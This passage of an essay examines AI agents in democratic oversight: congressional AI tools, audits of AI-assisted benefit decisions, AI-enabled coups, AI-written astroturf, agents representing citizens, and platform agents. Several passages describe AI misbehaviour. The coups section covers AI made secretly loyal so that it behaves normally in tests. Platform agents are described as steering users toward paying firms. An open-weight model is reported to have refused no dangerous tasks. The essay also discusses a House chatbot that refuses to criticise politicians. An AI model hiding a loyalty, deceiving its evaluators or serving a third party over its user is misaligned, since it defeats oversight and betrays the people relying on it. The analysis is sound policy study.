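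The executive branch is much larger than Congress, but it has been losing staff. According to CBPP, a Washington think tank, the federal government lost 220,000 civilian employees between January and November 2025, about 24 times the entire House staff. Agencies are adopting AI at the same time, and have reported 3,611 uses of it, including 445 that they class as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Congress therefore has to understand more software while overseeing agencies that have fewer experts it can question.

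Congress is also slow to get its own tools. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that security reviews of new technology often take more than a year, and that some applicants never get a formal answer. AI companies release major updates every few months, so a tool can be out of date before staff are allowed to use it. Wilson, who trains congressional staff at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, wants quick reviews for low-risk tools and full reviews for any that handle sensitive data.

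Caution has drawbacks in research too. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which supplies Congress with nonpartisan analysis, has tested AI on bill summaries for years, yet thousands of bills still lack a summary. The acting Librarian of Congress, whose institution includes CRS, said it could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive platform would sit unused. She has a point about bills that would otherwise have no summary. But a member who votes based on a false summary may be worse off than one who knows she hasn't read the bill, so an unchecked draft at least needs a clear label.

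### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to supervise the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature checks a sample of agency actions for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine decisions and complain about them, and steps in when they do. They argued that Congress had good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend a lot of time on decisions that nobody minds, while alarms bring politicians complaints from voters and credit for resolving them.

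Members of the House already receive many warnings about problems at agencies through constituents' requests for help. In the first half of 2026, constituents submitted more than 135,000 online privacy forms, which allow an office to take up their case with an agency. Each office used to see only its own cases. The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes a tool called CaseCompass that combines casework from different offices and uses AI to label it in more detail, so that staff can see whether a delayed pension is one mistake or part of a pattern. Only 18 offices are in the pilot, so for now the tool could easily miss a problem concentrated among other offices' constituents.

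A better view of complaints won't reveal harm that nobody complains about. People on a secret watch list may not know they are on it, and someone who receives a benefit by mistake has no reason to report it. Only a patrol is likely to find such cases, and patrols used to require many hours of skilled reading.

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year with AI assistance, and a committee wants to know how often those decisions are wrong. An auditor could check 400 randomly chosen files. If 20 contained a wrong decision, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. At two hours a file, the audit would take 800 hours. If an agent first arranges the evidence and marks the passages that matter, the auditor may need only fifteen minutes a file, or 100 hours in total. The committee could then audit eight agencies in the time one takes without the agent.

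However, random samples often miss rare faults. If a software error affects one claimant in a thousand, a sample of 400 files will include no affected claimant about two-thirds of the time. An agent could read all 100,000 files. If it caught every affected claimant and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the auditor would have about 1,100 files to check.

| Method | Files a person checks | Hours of work | What it can show |
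|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, read by hand | 400 | 800 | How common errors are |
| Random sample, prepared by an agent | 400 | 100 | How common errors are |
| Agent reads every file, person checks the flags | 1,100 | 275 | Which people a rare fault affected |

Agents can therefore make patrols affordable, at least where the files are digital and the auditor can tell whether a decision was right. Politicians still have a reason to prefer alarms, because a careful audit that finds few errors wins them very little credit. Patrols may suit permanent audit bodies better. The best known in the United States is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress and whose auditors don't have to win elections.

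### Making complex government understandable

Caputo thinks the difficulty of overseeing agencies goes back to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. He describes a "capability-accountability trap": a government needs specialists to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and voters then can't follow what the specialists do. The law has mostly responded by checking procedure, such as whether an agency kept a record and answered objections, because outsiders can judge that. These procedures have themselves become a burden. A recent revision of the American limit on fine-particle air pollution, which changed one number, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

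Caputo proposes making agencies more "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it. For Congress, he suggests a database of major rules and the evidence behind them, which staff could question through an AI assistant. They could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, or get an alert when an agency reinterprets an old law.

For example, suppose a rule would cost $900 million now and prevent 100 deaths ten years from now, and the agency values each life saved at $12 million. The agency has to discount the future benefit to compare it with the cost. At 2% a year, the benefit is worth $984 million today and the rule passes the cost-benefit test. At 7%, it is worth $610 million and the rule fails. An agent could find the discount rate on page 140 of the agency's analysis and show that the result depends on it. Even without training in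 economics, a legislator can have an opinion on how much deaths ten years away should count, and Caputo wants such choices to stay with people.

An agency could design an assistant that stresses a rule's benefits and plays down its costs, so Caputo would have GAO, CRS or a similar body build the one for Congress. His broader argument depends on checking getting cheaper relative to the complexity of the systems being checked. He admits that if audit costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, his reforms will only add another layer of paperwork.

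### Reviewing a decision that an AI helped make

In an invented case, a woman loses her disability benefit. The agency's AI system had read her file and recommended stopping the payments, and an official approved. The agency's inspector general assigns an AI agent to find out what happened. The agent needs several kinds of records.

| Record | What the reviewing agent can check |
|---|---|
| Inputs: her file as it stood on the day | Whether evidence was missing or out of date |
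| The AI system's version and instructions | Which system produced the recommendation, and whether it had recently changed |
| Tool use: each search or database query, and the result | Whether it looked up the right person and the right rule |
| Outputs: the recommendation and its stated reasons | Whether the evidence it cites exists |
| The official's actions, with times | Whether anyone had time to read the file |

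The agent can use these to put the events in order. The AI system searched a medical database on 10 May, but the database had not updated since March and lacked a hospital letter from April. The system wrote that she'd had no recent treatment. The official approved the recommendation 90 seconds later. It was one of 300 approvals in an eight-hour day, an average of 96 seconds each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Caputo recommends watching for approvals this fast and for officials who never reject a recommendation.

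If the agency has kept the old version of the model, the agent can run it again with and without the April letter. One run of each proves little, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. But if the model recommends stopping the benefit in 19 of 20 runs without the letter and in 2 of 20 with it, the missing letter very probably mattered. The agent can then search for everyone else whose records were out of date that spring, and those claimants may get their benefits back without having complained.

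An AI system's written reasons may sound convincing without reflecting what produced its answer, so the repeated runs are better evidence. The reviewer can't learn from any log what the official was thinking, recover a search that the agency never recorded, or rerun a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

Agencies therefore need to plan for review before they switch a system on. Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" for each important system, listing the system's purpose, test results, later changes and the official responsible. If an update substantially changed who got benefits, the agency would have to announce and explain it. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed proper audits, though claimants could still challenge it by pointing to a specific flaw. This would give agencies a reason to test their systems, but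 it would also make the auditors very important. Internal auditors may share their colleagues' blind spots, and Caputo says outside auditors, such as GAO and the inspectors general, would need more technical staff.

A reviewer who sees all these records usually can't publish them, because they may include other patients' medical details, classified information or a supplier's trade secrets. Caputo suggests showing disputed material to a court and the claimant's experts on condition that they keep it confidential. He also argues that a supplier's system that is too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights.

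Secrecy is a greater obstacle in national security, where the person affected by a decision may never learn it was made. The supplier may not know either, and OpenAI accepts in its principles for national security partnerships that its view of highly sensitive work may "appropriately be limited". It says it won't support uses that evade oversight, and that risky systems should let authorised officials examine how agencies use them, with audit logs where the risk warrants it. An inspector general with access to those logs may be the only outsider who could discover a mistake.

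### What legislatures do with AI now

Most AI use in Congress so far is ordinary office work. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and adopted it the next year. At a House hearing, a speaker said that 150 members' offices had licences and that every office could have them from January 2026. In June, the House released a secure chatbot to all its staff. The Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026) describes a protected system in which staff can build their own tools, and says some have started building tools that summarise bills or monitor debates.

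The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report based on more than two dozen interviews, describes less orderly use of AI. The House had bought 6,000 Copilot licences, but only about half were in use. One representative's office filed a summary of a defence amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded", which a staffer had copied from a chatbot. House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' personal information or let AI finalise legislation, but many staff didn't know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them.

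A few uses come closer to oversight. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write questions for them. People familiar with the House's operations said it had adopted the tools quickly partly to keep pace with the executive. The effect may be larger in legislatures that have fewer staff. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where members have no full-time staff, uses AI for research, letters, speeches and drafting laws. But better questions help only if someone asks them and follows up on the answers. There is no good evidence yet that AI has led Congress to uncover more misconduct or change more decisions.

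Brazil's Federal Senate uses AI to help bring the public's questions into its hearings. People can submit questions through a website or a free phone line, and in 2024 they sent 69,000 for 440 hearings, or about 157 per hearing. According to *From Citizen to Senator* (Noveck, Dias De Queiroz and colleagues, 2025), a 15-person team uses AI to select the most relevant questions and passes them to the committee chair. Noveck and colleagues say that senators read or responded to 90% of the questions. That would be about 140 per hearing, so the figure may refer only to the selected questions. The Senate has also tried using AI to write reports on hearings.

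Selecting questions gives the Senate's AI some influence over what ministers and experts have to answer. If it favours fluent writing, it could choose a lobbyist's polished question over a nurse's clumsy one about a drug shortage. Publishing the rejected questions next to the selected ones would let people check for this.

### Coups and the case for sharing capable AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Like Lazar and Cuéllar, they worry that obedient AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. They describe three dangers. A head of state could openly build military and government systems loyal to him personally. A developer or official could make a system secretly loyal to someone, so that it behaves normally in tests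 and later acts on that person's behalf. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

The main reason to equip several branches of government with AI agents is the danger of one group having exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Suppose a defence ministry plans to let AI agents run its supply and communications systems. A legislative committee with its own capable agents could test the ministry's agents in thousands of simulated emergencies, including some with unlawful orders, and check who can change their instructions. It could withhold funding until the ministry fixed the problems it found.

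The committee's agents would be much less useful once a coup had begun, because legislatures don't command troops. The proposal therefore works best as a condition of buying such systems. Equal access to a chatbot also doesn't give the legislature equal power if only the executive has the secret records, the computing power and the authority to act.

Sharing capable AI also creates another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. Congressional staff have not always been careful; one aide told The Washington Post that he had exported years of text messages into a personal Claude account to track his dealings with journalists. An oversight agent might hold the names of whistleblowers or details of a secret programme, and a single leak would give the executive a good excuse to refuse to hand over more records. It would be safer to keep each investigation on a separate, secure system,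 log every search, and end the agent's access when the investigation closes.

A legislature's majority may also support the person it is supposed to restrain. In Congress, the majority party chairs the committees and largely controls their power to demand documents. It could leave the president's agencies alone and use AI agents to investigate universities, charities or local officials it dislikes, and by making investigations easier, the agents would make this kind of harassment easier too. Giving the minority party equal use of the tools and equal access to records would help, though a majority that wanted to protect the president would have little reason to agree.

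### Help from a company Congress may investigate

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI offered to help oversight bodies keep up with national security agencies that use AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year, more than twice the $2.15 million that Wilson had asked Congress to spend on similar needs. The company also plans to test tools that help officials examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind an AI-assisted decision. The institutions will keep control of the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials will see.

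This is close to what the inspector general needed in the disability case, and it addresses the worry that a supplier could bury an embarrassing result. But it also means the public will learn nothing unless the institution publishes. OpenAI says it will judge the project by whether reviewers can do their jobs better and whether the public has stronger reasons to trust how the government uses AI. Both are hard to measure, and it would be more informative to count how many decisions reviewers examined, how many errors they found, and how many of those errors the agency corrected.

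OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. It supplies governments with AI for national security, so its review tools may have to find faults in decisions that its own models helped to make. A reviewing model with the same weaknesses as the model under review could miss the same mistakes without anyone intending it. Congress may also want to investigate OpenAI. In September 2026, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called for the government to examine systemic failures involving AI agents with a view to regulating them. A committee that relied on one company's free credits for its work might hesitate to summon that company's executives, or might lose its best tool in the middle of the inquiry.

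Suppliers can also influence oversight in less dramatic ways. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. This is sensible for a taxpayer-funded tool, but much legitimate oversight involves criticising politicians. A staffer who asks which of a minister's statements conflict with the records shouldn't have to depend on what a company counts as criticism.

Caputo would require audit rights and the ability to switch suppliers, and would have the public sector develop its own AI for the most important functions. Wilson warns that custom models bought through multi-year contracts will be out of date on delivery. She would instead give support agencies small sums to compare at least two products. An oversight body could compare products by planting fifty known errors in copies of old files and counting how many each one finds. It could also keep an open-weight model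 on its own computers as a fallback during an investigation.

Using AI agents to read agency files is probably worth some dependence on the companies that supply them, because otherwise most of the files would likely go unread. But a committee that investigates one of these companies, such as OpenAI, should use another company's model or one of its own, and pay for it from its own budget.

### When nobody wants to look

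Caputo concedes that no AI tool can make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to. The past two years are a discouraging example. While Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, the House bought thousands of AI licences and opened an AI sandbox. Yet the campaign group CREW judges in *The top five priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) that Congress also allowed unprecedented corruption during this time. CREW is a committed critic of President Trump, but few people would argue that a party doesn't investigate its own president because it lacks software.

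The executive can also weaken the oversight bodies themselves. American law provides for more than 70 inspectors general, and the president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's approval (CBPP, 2025). Trump dismissed 17 at once, according to the Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity*. Government Executive, a trade publication, reported that a court found he had obviously broken the law but did not reinstate them. It also reported that most of the newly confirmed replacements had previously worked in his administration. If an AI agent reports to a loyal appointee, even its most thorough findings may not lead to any change.

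GAO faces a similar problem. It found that the administration had broken the Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. Its head then retired, and in December 2026 a Senate committee advanced Trump's nominee to replace him, Eric Ueland, who had helped oversee the administration's resistance to GAO. A coalition of groups from across the political spectrum wants Congress to choose the head of GAO instead, Government Executive reports. By contrast, a House bill would abolish the council through which inspectors general coordinate their work. CREW and other nonprofits oppose the bill in their *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026).

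The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats both houses from January 2027, and proposals for stronger oversight followed quickly. The consumer campaign group Public Citizen published *New Oversight Roadmap for 120th Congress Outlines Key Accountability Priorities* (2026) the day after the vote. In *Good government groups see an opening to rebuild — and reform — agency oversight*, Newhouse (2026) reports that experts from several nonprofits want the new Congress to strengthen oversight in general as well as investigate this administration. Democrats had begun to prepare before the election. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Making Plans to Clean Up Government* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on bills to limit a president's emergency powers and plans to protect the Justice Department from presidential influence.

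Trump can veto such bills, so the Democrats will find it easier to start investigations than to change the law. The new committees will have roughly the same number of staff and the same AI tools as the old ones. If they uncover much more in 2027, it will probably be mainly because they were more willing to investigate. Agents could still affect how much of the material they review before the next election.

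## Agents that organise and speak for groups

Legislators who would rather not investigate an ally may change their minds if enough voters demand it. But each voter has little to gain from making that demand, while the officials and companies who would be investigated may have a lot to lose. AI agents could help large groups organise and could even speak for their members, though wealthy interests can use the same tools.

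### Why large groups struggle to act

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a new rule would let a gas company charge a million households an extra $20 a year. The company would gain $20 million a year, so it can sensibly spend $1 million on lobbyists. A household might spend five hours fighting the charge, but it would save the same $20 if other people won without its help. If every household reasons this way, nobody fights. Small groups have less trouble, because each member has more at stake and the others notice who isn't helping.

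Making participation easier doesn't remove this problem. If one household's effort raises the chance of stopping the charge by one in 10,000, it is worth a fifth of a cent to the household. An agent might cut the work from five hours to one minute, but even a minute of someone's time is worth more than a fifth of a cent. Agents help mainly because people aren't as calculating as the theory assumes, and someone who is angry about her gas bill may give up a minute but not an evening.

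Olson thought large groups usually had to compel people to join or offer them something that only members could get. A tenants' association could offer its members an agent that handles deposit disputes. People would join to get their deposits back, and their dues could pay for a campaign on rents.

Agents could summarise members' demands, keep up the pressure after a protest and help people find each other. For example, with permission from the people they represent, they could compare bills and identify 3,000 customers whom a company had overcharged in the same way. They could also collect conditional promises, such as a tenant's offer to withhold her rent if 200 neighbours do the same, and reveal the names only once enough people had signed up.

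But each of those tenants has to risk eviction on the first of the month. She needs to trust her neighbours the way Tunisia's union members trusted each other. An agent can tell her that 200 people have promised to join, but it can't take the risk for her, and it can't strike or vote.

### A party that builds its own tools

In organising, the Japanese political party Team Mirai has tried hardest to improve how people agree on demands. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded the party in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament that July. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the more powerful lower house, with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of the total, according to Asia Times (2026).

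One of its tools is an AI interviewer that asks people about a policy and follows up on their answers. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that it had conducted more than 8,200 interviews by December 2025. In a consultation on a bill to shrink the Diet, AI condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings, with references to individual interviews. One person spent forty minutes on the subject and resisted the interviewer's questions about which seats to cut, arguing that the Diet had to show it could reform itself. A multiple-choice survey would probably have missed that point.

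Another tool, Idobata, turns a conversation with a chatbot into a proposed change to the party's manifesto. The first full version of the manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, including 190 made through the chatbot. So it accepted about 2% of the chatbot's suggestions but most of the couple of hundred that people submitted without it. People who edited the text directly had to use a website designed for programmers, so they may have been more expert or made more technical corrections. Still, the 190 changes were more than twice as many as Anno had accepted from all sources for his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo.

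Anno decides which suggestions to accept. He knows that the people who use the tools are not a representative sample, so he uses the tools to find views he hadn't considered rather than to count votes. He also wants the tools to keep working without a charismatic leader. He had visited Taiwan, where an official consultation site called Join was used less and lost its engineering support after its champion, the digital minister Audrey Tang, left the government. Even if software keeps collecting suggestions after a leader leaves, the next leader can ignore them.

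A political party has advantages over a campaign group. It can vote on laws, and its supporters can vote for another party at the next election if it stops listening. Japan also funds parties from taxes, and Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) puts Team Mirai's public funding after the February election at about $5 million. The same article reports that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills and one that shows where political money goes.

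According to Schneier on Security, the party has promised to base its questions in committee hearings on what the public tells it. Those questions would be a more direct test of public influence than the number of interviews. The party has so few seats that it needs other parties' help to pass anything. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party plans to submit some bills jointly with other parties and to limit its candidates in the local elections of spring 2027.

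### When messages become cheap

Groups without seats in parliament usually have to persuade decision-makers that many people agree with them. Letters, like marches before the internet, used to be fairly good evidence of this because they took effort. An official who received a thousand letters could assume that some of the writers cared enough to remember the issue when they voted.

Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that residents strongly oppose a new rule or hardly care about it. If each letter takes an hour to write, the board has a 90% chance of receiving a thousand letters when residents strongly oppose the rule, and a 5% chance when they hardly care. Receiving a thousand letters should therefore raise its estimate of the probability of strong opposition from 50% to about 95%. If AI lets any small group produce the letters, those chances rise to 95% and 90%, and the same thousand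 letters should raise the estimate only to about 51%.

The loss affects sincere people too, because the board can't tell which letters took an hour to write. But a letter with new information keeps its value. If an electrician explains that older flats in the area lack the wiring for a heat pump, the board can check the claim whether or not a machine wrote the letter.

Mass comment campaigns are older than language models. Brookings' *More than spam* looked for identical comments on 359 rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency and found at least one campaign on 57 of them. Identical wording showed officials that someone had organised the comments, but AI can remove that clue by wording every message differently.

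In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules encouraging a switch from gas to electric heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, although most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The consultant who hired CiviClick did not answer questions about who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which opposed the rules.

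Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to establish how common unauthorised emails were. Even if those five people were typical, the share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

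CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign, though it sells AI tools for personalising messages. It says it contacted more than half a million people to find supporters. The emails may not have decided the vote, since almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many were worried about the cost. The board could learn more about how strongly people felt from their attendance than from the emails, but meetings are harder for shift workers to attend. If a board wants to know what residents in general think, it should survey a random sample of them.

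A campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area has a clearer link to an interest group's money. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes how the Common Sense Coalition, organised by the Bay Area Council, used an "AI-integrated" platform called Speak4 to email the region's air board. The Sierra Club campaigns on the other side, but it cites the San Francisco Chronicle's finding that at least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports the oil company's donation to a group that opposed the area's heat pump rule. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

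A donation doesn't prove that Chevron ordered any emails, and a platform that offers AI may not have used it for every message. But the amount fits Olson's argument well. Chevron's $150,000 comes to about five cents for each of the 2.8 million affected households, and collecting even that much from each of them to support the rule would be very hard.

### Real people, machine-written messages

A campaign can ask real people to send its messages instead of using their names without consent. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser chooses a message, such as opposition to a tax bill. AI then writes thousands of versions, each in the style of a particular supporter, and the supporters post them from their own accounts with a couple of taps. Software tracks which versions do well and adjusts the next round. The supporters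 are real, but readers think that thousands of people reached the same view independently.

Kunst and colleagues compare the favourable version to a labour union. Individual residents who oppose a company's plans are easy to ignore, especially when the company can buy advertising. Coordinating their posts lets them pool the little attention each gets. AI also helps people who have a clear opinion but struggle to write persuasively. In a dictatorship, thousands of critics could post at the same moment, so that no one had to go first.

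On the unfavourable view, the supporters are proxies who lend their names to someone else's campaign. They approve messages they did not write, for a strategy they may not know about, and their friends trust the messages because a friend seems to have written them. Kunst and colleagues suggest that the main wrong may be hiding the organiser rather than using AI to write. A person who gets help wording an opinion she already holds does not mislead anyone about what she thinks.

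Kunst and colleagues set four conditions for the union comparison to hold. Poorly funded groups must be able to use the system on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who is behind a message, who pays for it and what it is for. They must also be able to change the text substantially. Finally, the organiser must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. Kunst and colleagues conclude that commercial systems meet none of these conditions. Some of their evidence comes from companies' advertising, which may exaggerate what the products do, so their conclusion is better supported for the business model than for every campaign.

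Team Mirai's Action Board awards supporters points for reposting the party's content, putting up posters and handing out leaflets. More than 19,000 people had used it by late November 2025. Supporters and anyone who sees a party poster know which party is behind the campaign. By contrast, residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, who had turned against the camera company Flock encountered a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that critics accused the group of astroturfing, or disguising an organised campaign as a spontaneous one.

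The union comparison is also weak because a posting app pools only its users' words, which officials have good reason to discount. A union's members can stop work, and they usually elect their leaders and vote on a deal. A group that wants officials to take its agent-written messages seriously should say how many members it has, how many approved the message and who paid for it, and let someone independent check.

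### Letting an agent take your seat

Agents could also represent people inside a discussion instead of sending messages to it from outside. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 Americans, recruited online to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. The task was to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. For example, a budget for deepfakes could go to detection tools, public education, punishing people who post them, or helping people get them removed.

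Each participant tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people, while another AI drafted the budget.
- With a "pluralistic agent", an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took his or her place in a similar debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone.

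Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10 on average, with representation by an agent at 6.9, and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed just over half of the gap. People rated representation by an agent almost as fair as speaking for themselves, and the difference was not statistically significant.

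People's own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent had represented them. The difference is small but statistically significant. No group answered the budget question twice without a discussion in between, so some of the change may have had nothing to do with the discussion. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone's second answer was better than the first.

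Several participants complained that their agents gave way too easily, and one felt that the others had "steamrolled" his or her agent. A larger experiment with simulated people suggests these complaints were justified. An agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later in each round. In a version that used only Google's models, having an agent in the debate brought the result 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes than a debate without one. Writing 100 words at a time instead of five brought it about 3.4 points closer. If everyone learned this, debates might become longer and less cooperative. The choice of model also mattered, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five compared in the main experiment.

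The experiment doesn't test whether agents give people influence over an actual decision, because no real money depended on these budgets and no official had agreed to follow them. Participants also didn't talk to other people, since the rest of each group was AI. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split evenly on whether they would prefer it to being represented by an agent. Because nobody had to live with the result, their fairness ratings can't show whether people would accept a real loss that their agents had negotiated.

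### What people should keep for themselves

Lazar and Cuéllar want agents to act as citizens' advocates, but they also limit what people should delegate to them. They consider three tasks a democracy must perform: including everyone entitled to take part, forming a common agenda, and making decisions.

Lazar and Cuéllar argue that being included in person has a value that a stand-in can't supply. If a city consults agents that speak for migrant workers, it may learn what the workers want, but the workers have not taken part and the other residents have not had to deal with them. Part of an agenda's value likewise comes from how people arrive at it. Someone who came to demand more parking may listen to a neighbour in a wheelchair and end up wanting wider pavements. Lazar and Cuéllar are strictest about final decisions, because the losing side has to be able to see how a decision was made and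 challenge it, and very few people can do that with a complicated AI system. They are happy for agents to explain, translate and find common ground at every stage, provided that people make the decisions.

The best reply is that few people take part now. Most residents will never attend a planning meeting, and their elected representatives have never asked most of them about planning. Anthis and colleagues trace the idea of agents taking part on people's behalf to earlier proposals such as César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" (2019), in which every citizen has a digital twin that participates for them. Agents could attend hundreds of meetings, including technical ones that would take a person months of study to follow and confidential ones that ordinary people can't enter. People already delegate to politicians, lawyers and unions, and an agent that has interviewed someone may know her views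 better than her member of parliament does.

This is a strong argument for using agents where the alternative is silence. The experiment also slightly weakens the objection about agendas, since people's views moved almost as much when an agent took their place. But it strengthens the objection about decisions. A resident who lost a vote could reasonably complain if the winners' agents had used a better model or written longer messages, and she would struggle to find out whether they had. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them.

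A tenants' association with 400 members could follow that advice fairly easily. Its agents could interview every member, including those who never come to meetings, and negotiate with the landlord until there were two or three possible deals. The members would then meet to debate the deals and vote, and anyone who couldn't come could vote by post. This would take longer than letting the agents settle the matter overnight, but members who had chosen the agreement might be willing to withhold their rent if the landlord later broke it.

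## Keeping an agent loyal to the person it serves

After interviewing 400 tenants, an association's agents have information on who is behind on the rent, who would settle for half and who would never join a rent strike. The landlord would pay well for it. The tenants need to be sure the agents work only for them, even though outside companies trained the model, run the computers and can change the terms of service.

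### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that, by default, most people will get agents that also serve somebody else. They compare agents to other intermediaries. A lawyer represents one client and should put that client first. A large online marketplace stands between buyers and sellers, takes a cut of their dealings and decides what they can do on its site. A platform agent would be like the marketplace, because the company that controls it can profit from what its user buys and reads. An agent advocate would be more like the lawyer, because its user would control it and it would have no competing obligation to a platform.

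Suppose a tenant needs a van to move house. On a website, she can scroll past the sponsored firms and call another firm directly. If she asks a platform's agent to book the van, it may choose a firm that pays the platform a commission, and she may never see the alternatives. The agent may also have access to messages showing that she has to leave by Friday and will accept a high price. After several years it has so much information about her that a new agent would seem useless by comparison, so she stays.

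Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to come first because the platforms already have the users, as well as data on how people work that helps in building agents. The platforms can also buy or undercut smaller rivals. Newer AI companies may not be an alternative, since several want to become platforms themselves.

The paper proposes three measures to change this. One is for governments to give the public broad access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. A company that publishes an open-weight model can use the licence to forbid agents that take revenue away from it, so Kapoor and colleagues also want democracies to develop public models.

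They also want open standards for interoperability and safety. A common way to communicate would let agents from different suppliers deal with each other, and would prevent a company from keeping its users by making its agent work well only with its own products. Each agent would carry a digital certificate that describes its abilities and identifies, perhaps by a code number, someone responsible for it. Clearing houses, modelled on the systems behind online payments, would check dealings between agents for fraud and collusion. A user could tell her agent to deal only with agents of similar ability, to reduce the risk of being outbargained by a better one.

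Finally, regulators would prevent platforms from shutting agent advocates out of the market. They could forbid platforms from blocking agents' access to the pages that human users see, and require platforms to let users take their data to a competitor.

### The case for the platform's agent

Many people may reasonably prefer a platform agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that it is likely to be more convenient, and that platforms have more engineers and established security practices. If a platform's agent empties a customer's bank account, she can complain to a company with an address, a reputation and the money to compensate her. A volunteer project that supplies a free agent may have none of these, and if she downloads a model and runs it herself, there may be nobody to sue.

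Independent agents can also be more dangerous to other people. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. According to the article, no developer can enforce safeguards once people have downloaded a model. A platform, by contrast, can suspend a customer who uses its agent to commit fraud.

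Liability works well for the empty bank account, because the customer notices it and can prove her loss. It helps much less with the van, since she will probably never find out that another firm would have charged $40 less. Even participants in Anthropic's trading experiment, who compared their results afterwards, didn't rate the weaker agent's deals as less fair. So a platform agent may be the better choice to protect a bank account from thieves, but a poor one in a dispute with the platform or a business that pays the platform.

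Kapoor and colleagues admit that the supplier of an agent advocate also needs to make money and may later turn the advocate into a platform agent. Being able to leave easily therefore protects a user better than choosing a well-meaning supplier.

### Five places where an agent can be turned or stopped

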